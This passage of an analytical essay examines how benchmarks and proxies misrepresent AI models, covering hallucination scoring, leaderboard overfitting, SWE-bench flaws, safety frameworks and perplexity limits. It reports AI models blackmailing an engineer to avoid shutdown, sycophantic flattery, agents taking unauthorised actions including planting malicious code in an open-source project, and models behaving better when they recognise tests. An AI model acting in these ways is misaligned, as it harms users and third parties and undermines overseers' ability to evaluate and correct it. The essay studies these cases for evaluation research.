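Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). An examiner who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident should therefore set t = c/(1 + c). Multiplying out gives t + tc = c, so c(1 − t) = t and:

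c = t/(1 − t)

A 50% threshold requires a penalty of 1, a 75% threshold requires 3, and a 90% threshold requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) With a penalty of 3, the model that is 20% sure averages 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2 points by guessing, so it should abstain.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions on a 100-question test correctly without guessing. The first model abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses at all of them and gets 8 right and 32 wrong.

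| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | −28 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential evaluations, most of them from two popular leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, language models rate replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its rubric might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6, so it may reward guessing too. Rewarding guesses matters more on a hard multiple-choice exam, where a model often has to guess, than on IFEval, which checks whether models obey instructions such as avoiding commas and where there is seldom a reason to abstain.

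A common response to hallucination is to build another test for it. Kalai and colleagues doubt that this is enough while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. In the example above, if nine benchmarks don't penalize errors and a tenth deducts 1 point per error, the bold model averages 64.8, still above the cautious model's 60. But their argument depends on the size of the penalty. If the tenth benchmark deducts 3 points per error, the bold model's average drops to 58.4, below the cautious model's.

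They would rather change the scoring of the benchmarks that already get the attention, and state in each question's instructions how confident a model must be to answer. Examiners could then vary this threshold to check whether the model abstains at the right times. When all developers report the same few benchmarks, a flaw in the scoring affects the whole field, but a handful of benchmark maintainers could also fix it.

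Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises scores, but this doesn't show that developers trained their models to guess. They also expect some hallucination however answers are graded, because of how models learn from text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Grading that rewards guessing helps explain why later training doesn't stop models from hallucinating.

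Differences between current models suggest that developers have some choice over how often their models guess. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The company's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A month later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All three developers face much the same popular benchmarks, so right-or-wrong grading does not force any of them to release a model that guesses on half the questions it fails to answer correctly.

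A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful, since one that always abstains has a rate of zero. AA-Omniscience therefore also reports an index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 68% but scored 46 on the index. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's index and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. A customer who looked only at accuracy would choose Fable 5.1, even though it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

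Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not among the top three on the index. Its score can't have been above 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Accuracy and index rankings also differed in earlier results. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index because it hallucinated less. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third on the index. These comparisons fit the theory, but they don't show that pursuing accuracy made models less honest, because nobody trained the same model for each goal separately.

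### Training on data from a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It ranks models by these votes, and by 2025 it had become one of the most closely watched leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data.

They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena conversations (0%, 30% or 70%). The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages.

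Singh and colleagues then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 challenging questions from Arena users. They used GPT-4o to pick the winner between each version's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU as an outside check.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

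The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU accuracy did not rise and may have fallen. The version with 70% Arena data scored 0.6 percentage points below the one with none. That gap could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference between two scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions is roughly 0.6 points. The version with an intermediate share of Arena data scored 2.1 points below the one with none, which is too large a gap to attribute to the sampling of questions. But Singh and colleagues trained each version only once, and repeated training runs can also give different results. The Arena data does not seem to have steadily damaged the model's knowledge, since the version with the most Arena data did not score worst.

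They interpret the result as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test instead of something generally useful. That is plausible because Arena questions are unusual. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Also, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received through the site in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

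But the experiment doesn't rule out a real improvement in conversation. The evidence that the gain means little comes from MMLU, another popular benchmark, which tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on conversations may make a model better at explaining things without teaching it more facts. A separate set of questions from ordinary users who had never visited the Arena would have been a better check.

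A developer can also raise its score without improving any model. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena before it released Llama 4, and that the site let some companies publish only their best result. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the top version's lead would be real, but some inflation would remain.

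Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained to its organisers, and they disclosed this. The training experiment doesn't depend on their account of how the site treated different companies, but only Cohere has the other training data needed to repeat the experiment exactly.

### Training that improves a safety test

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas in which AI models sometimes behaved very badly. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, tried to blackmail the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had pretrained before the dilemmas became public.

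The team began with training data that closely resembled the test. A model generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI system had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the team kept only examples in which the AI behaved well. They later added instructions that encouraged the AI to explain its ethical reasons, then removed the instructions and trained on the resulting answers. In a third, quite different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

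| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on three kinds of dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | close to 0% |

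Training on examples of good behaviour alone had a surprisingly small effect, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. Training on the advice matched the best results from the test-like data with about 1/28 as much text.

Anthropic also has an automated audit that looks for many kinds of misconduct in other situations. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Including ethical reasons in the training data therefore seems to help, but the difference between the training situation and the test may also matter. The model trained on the large set of test-like dilemmas did worse on the audit than the one trained on advice, even though that set also contained ethical reasons.

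In this experiment, training neither improved nor worsened the neglected property, good conduct in unfamiliar situations, but it made the test less informative. Before the training, a low rate of blackmail was some evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Afterwards, the same rate could simply mean that the model had learned to handle scenarios of that type. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

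Anthropic had used this approach in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods.

One of those methods teaches principles through text. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

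The original failure probably came from a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had worked for chatbots, but it gave the model little guidance on how to behave as an agent. Simply adding descriptions of tools to Anthropic's old training conversations reduced misbehaviour on the dilemmas, even though the model never needed the tools. The original problem thus resembles the streetlight effect, since safety work was concentrated on familiar chats. Training on copies of the test then added a problem of the kind Goodhart's law describes.

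These are the most informative experiments of their type because the team tested how models behaved in situations they had not been trained on. But Anthropic designed the training, the dilemmas and the audit, and used mainly its small and medium-sized models. The audit covers more situations than the dilemmas do, but a developer that trained against it for long enough could make it unreliable in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues also say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

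### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

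The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, a developer combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the update that account describes, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

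Changes that are harmless individually can together make training favour flattery, as a example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply has the higher total as long as users' ratings carry less than 3/7, or about 43%, of the weight. If three separate changes each shift 15% of the weight to users' ratings, starting from zero, the honest reply stays ahead after any one change, but all three bring the weight to 45% and the flattering reply scores higher.

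Before release, OpenAI's prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally showed good results. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users, whose ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers. It released the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

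Here the neglected property declined, and real users felt the effects. The case is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not publish sycophancy rates for the two versions. The thumbs-up signal may have been the main cause or a minor one.

The GPT-4o case is better evidence about how a company makes decisions. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests of hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress.

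The difficulty of measuring sycophancy is only a partial explanation, since xAI published sycophancy rates for Grok 4.1 later that year. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is a rough proxy or testers' judgement.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix a reported fault in an open-source Python program. Automatic tests check that the fault is gone and that the rest of the program still works. Some tasks were unclear or had unfair tests, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them. In August 2024, OpenAI released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon reported scores on it for almost every major model.

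Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, the tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.

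About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. If those tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so models without that knowledge would have had little room to improve.

Other evidence suggested that some models did have prior knowledge of the tasks. The tasks and their solutions are public, and many developers train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, including one each from Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included details from the program's later release notes, which revealed the name of a setting that the tests required.

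Flawed tests lower a model's score, and memorised solutions raise it. A score of 80% might therefore understate or overstate the model's coding ability, and a rise from 75% to 81% might come entirely from greater exposure to the answers.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes.

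### Would anyone accept the code?

Even a sound test checks only part of what programmers want. In open-source projects, a maintainer usually reads a proposed change before deciding whether to merge it into the program. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to judge 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether an AI model or a person had written each change.

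The maintainers' standards were strict, and partly a matter of taste. They accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes in the study, all of which the projects had adopted. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without it. With the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

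The 68% baseline comes from only 47 changes, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But moving the baseline by 7 points in either direction changes the adjusted gap by only 3 or 4 points, so the gap is real. Some rejected changes were only untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the fault, despite passing the tests.

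The maintainers also looked at 31 changes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found a wrongly rejected change for only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked at the tasks that were hardest for its model. The maintainers' review could also have missed a test that can reject correct solutions if the change it rejected was wrong anyway.

Over the period METR studied, acceptance by maintainers rose along with the test score. It may have risen 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the score, but this estimate is uncertain (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The study therefore gives strong evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful the models' code was, but little evidence that the overstatement grew as developers pursued the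 score. METR also cautions that the models had only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review.

Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, tried to build a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would merge a model's code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers write detailed criteria for each task, some of them essential. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets 0, and any other solution gets a weighted total.

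Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1, and adds work such as fixing security holes and making programs faster. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Scores dropped by very different amounts.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
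| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

Fewer than 8 points separated the six models on version 1.1, compared with almost 22 on version 2.0. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to last. Its developers may have tuned it, deliberately or not, to tasks like those in the older version, or it may cope badly with larger tasks. We can't tell which from the table, but the ranking is unlikely to be promotional, since Cognition made the benchmark and its own model came last.

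Outside scrutiny of FrontierCode is still limited. Epoch AI, a research organisation that rates the quality of benchmarks, labels the older test "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*) and the new series "Not enough info" (*FrontierCode 1.1*). Written criteria are also still a proxy. They can reward code that follows a project's conventions, but they can't show whether a model would respond well to a maintainer's objections over several days.

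### From models to researchers

These experiments and cases show that training or selecting a model by a proxy can raise the score without advancing the real goal. The crowding-out claim is about what people work on, which the training experiments hold constant. Singh and colleagues, for example, changed the mixture of data, but no researcher gave up another topic. In terms of the multitask model, they studied what an AI model gains from effort on the measured task, whereas crowding out requires effort on the unmeasured task to fall.

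The cases that show what people worked on don't follow a single pattern. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update, so the pursuit of user ratings had not eliminated that work, but the work had too little influence on the release. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues started with an easy way to improve the score, which was to train on scenarios like those in the test. They still looked for broader methods, because they thought that such training would probably fix the symptom and leave the harder, underlying problem.

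The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified might have shown whether its prestige had been drawing programmers away from work on code quality, but OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor in the same announcement. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation without naming a replacement, which offers a somewhat better opportunity to find out.

Cognition's FrontierCode shows that at least one company began to invest in measuring code quality in 2026. Cognition might have done so because the old benchmark had lost its prestige, because customers complained about untidy code, or because models had become good enough for quality to matter. Staff records from several developers could help separate these motives. If the pursuit of benchmark scores had been crowding out work on code quality, engineers should have moved from the first to the second soon after February 2026, and in larger numbers at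 companies that had promoted the score heavily.

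## Decisions about frontier models that rest on what can be tested

A misleading coding benchmark may lead a company to buy the wrong tool. For the most powerful models, test results also help determine whether a developer releases the model and with what precautions.

### From a test result to a release

The leading developers have written safety frameworks, policies that specify in advance which test results require which safeguards. A typical framework covers a few severe harms, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

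The thresholds describe real-world effects, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers can't test these effects directly, so they use proxies, such as questions about laboratory work, and judge what score would correspond to the threshold. Under STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers should explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. Without that last explanation, readers know the score and that the model was released, but not how the developer reasoned from one to the other.

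Developers started with capability partly because it is easier to score. Either the model breaks into the test network or it doesn't. There is also a good logical reason, which a simple product shows:

risk per opportunity = c × p × s

Here p is the chance that the model attempts something harmful, s is the chance that safeguards fail to stop the attempt, and c is the chance that the attempt then succeeds. If c is 1 in 10,000, the risk can't exceed 1 in 10,000 even if the model always tries and safeguards always fail, so evaluators can establish that limit without measuring the model's inclinations.

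This argument needs a trustworthy value for c. One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or stopped too soon. The argument also weakens as models improve. In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access. Once c is close to 1, a claim that the risk is 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that p × s is about that small.

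Developers have less practice at showing this. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's scaling policy had come into force mainly to address deliberate misuse by people. The report was practice for future obligations concerning harm that starts with the model itself, and it concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models of summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Well-known general benchmarks help little here because they barely cover the loss-of-control risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

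### What a clean result rules out

A propensity test has to measure how often a model does something in ordinary use, but the behaviour that matters most may be very rare.

Suppose a model behaves badly with probability p each time, and n independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

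(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0. This gives the "rule of three":

p ≤ 3/n

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A popular model gets a million uses very quickly, and at that rate it would fail in about 3,000 of them. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 trials can't establish that. Lowering the upper limit to one failure per million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

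The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester runs 25 scenarios 40 times each, the 1,000 trials may not be independent. In the worst case, where the model behaves the same way every time a scenario is repeated, the limit is about 11% of scenarios instead of 0.3%.

Refusals also shrink the sample. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage and confirmed no instances, but they also encountered frequent refusals. A refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the task. If a model declined 400 of 1,000 tasks, only 600 trials would be informative, and the upper limit on its sabotage rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.5%.

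When a behaviour is rare, evaluators can test for a more common one instead. Gray Swan, whose cheating rates for AI agents appear above, argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems when the stakes are higher, TechRadar reports. Such cheating is a reasonable warning sign. Its absence is weaker evidence that a model will behave well when the stakes are higher, because good behaviour on familiar tests may not carry over, as Anthropic found when it trained a model on dilemmas resembling its own blackmail test.

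A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Let r be the share of trials it recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. The testers then observe a failure rate of:

p(1 − r)

If the true failure rate is 1%, but the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and never fails in those, the observed rate is 0.1%, and 1,000 trials have a 37% chance of showing no failures. After a clean result, the upper limit on the true rate becomes 3/(n(1 − r)), where n is the number of trials and r is the share the model recognises. Here that limit is 3%. If the model recognises every trial, the result provides no information about the true rate.

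Testers seldom know r. They can count how often a model writes that it is being tested, but it may notice without writing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. It also reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from deployment. More trials of the same kind would reduce the margin of error but would not close that gap.

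### An attack the model had called harmful

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had been running a routine test of hacking ability, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 cases in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done things that nobody had authorised. The worst was an agent's attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

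The setup made this behaviour more likely. AISI had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. The testers also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

In October AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked the project. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. Yet when AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, its answers often described attacking as harmful.

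Asking a model whether an attack is wrong is easier than observing its conduct, but its conduct matters more. The question takes seconds and has an agreed answer, so it would fit easily into a benchmark of several thousand items. Observing conduct required tools, a network, a long task and staff to reconstruct what the agent had done. A developer that relied on the questions would have had reassuring results for a model that went on to attack. The finding shows that stated judgement and conduct can differ in a case where the difference matters, but it covers only one scenario with an impossible task, so it doesn't show how often they differ.

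Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have better dispositions, be better at recognizing tests, or both. A more realistic test would help to separate these explanations, but realism can put outsiders at risk. In the July incident, the agents could reach real people because the institute had connected them to the open internet. A sealed simulation protects outsiders but gives the model more clues that nothing is at stake.

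### Agreement for a different reason

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to non-public material. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received an unredacted version. In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR found in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

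Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that section in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was therefore relying on c, the factor in the product above that is most likely to rise with the next model.

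METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That second doubt limits how much anyone can learn from a reassuring result. Suppose a method reports "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be only about 83% sure after seeing that result, because the method would probably report low risk either way.

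Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR saw what was missing, whereas developers' reports on social impact leave readers unsure what a blank entry means.

### The time horizon

A single figure for capability is very attractive if limited capability keeps the risk low. The best-known one is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In a passage reposted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic calls METR's study one of the most widely cited capability assessments. Epoch AI uses the time horizon as one of four measures of whether AI progress has accelerated.

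METR's measure of AI progress is appealing because it outlasts individual benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test is easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for a recent model, so METR combined three sets of tasks. One set has 66 short software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another gives human experts eight hours to make progress on a problem. METR puts all the tasks on one scale, based on how long a human expert needs. Many readers took the resulting trend as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, which Second Thoughts considers a misreading.

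The choice of 50% matters a great deal. A simple curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus discusses a chart that put the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at about 16 hours. If β were 1, a model with that horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Marcus objects that a 50% success standard does not address reliability and that the tasks cover only software.

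Both points are fair, and the first matters greatly to a business that wants to leave an agent unattended, but it matters less for some dangers. An attacker who succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, so a low success rate is not very reassuring if the attacker loses little by failing and the failures go unnoticed.

METR has been open about the measure's weaknesses. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that METR staff had warned such measurements were "extremely noisy", and cited an estimate with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which would be nearly two years of progress if the horizon doubled every six months. A developer that had promised extra safeguards at 24 hours would not know whether its model had reached that threshold.

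The horizon also describes performance under ideal conditions. Anthropic compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with data from Claude Code, its programming tool, where 99.9% of turns ended within about 42 minutes. As Anthropic points out, METR's figure is how long the task would take a person, while the Claude Code figure is how long the model ran. In real use the model also stops to ask questions, and users interrupt it.

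### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number, perplexity, that could be used to govern the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November and proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

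Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over N tokens is:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e^L, so L is also called log-perplexity. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, L is 0.92 and perplexity is 2.5. This is about the uncertainty of a choice among two or three equally likely tokens.

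Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, measured on the company's internal code. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, and the final one is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
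| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not specify a first limit or a date.

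Perplexity is about as easy to measure as anything in AI, since the text itself supplies the right answers. But Pachocki argues for it because tests of particular skills saturate and cover only the skills somebody thought to test, not because it is convenient. Lower perplexity has repeatedly come with abilities that nobody had planned, so a drop might be a sign of a danger that no test covers yet. It can't be used to identify the danger, since nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at 0.76.

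### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures finished models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

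| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's curve, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together although they are almost three years apart.

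Pachocki had conceded this point, listing advances outside pretraining among perplexity's four weaknesses. Another weakness is that nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some text is inherently unpredictable. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove 15%. The meaning of a numerical limit therefore depends on this unmeasured floor.

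Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the figure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). This is Goodhart's law in reverse, since a limit gives developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is, rather than better as on a leaderboard.

Even a choice made without intent to mislead, such as how to split text into tokens, can change a model's average loss. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 90. Their average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but not differences in test data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that one can compare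 only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights.

The third objection resembles the multitask model. If a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Scores on Anthropic's automated misalignment audit also fell as the pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. A limit that favoured small pretrained models with heavy reinforcement learning might therefore make behaviour worse. Kaplan adds that the models' growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison, and four models from one company are weak evidence for a general trend.

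### The case for an imperfect yardstick

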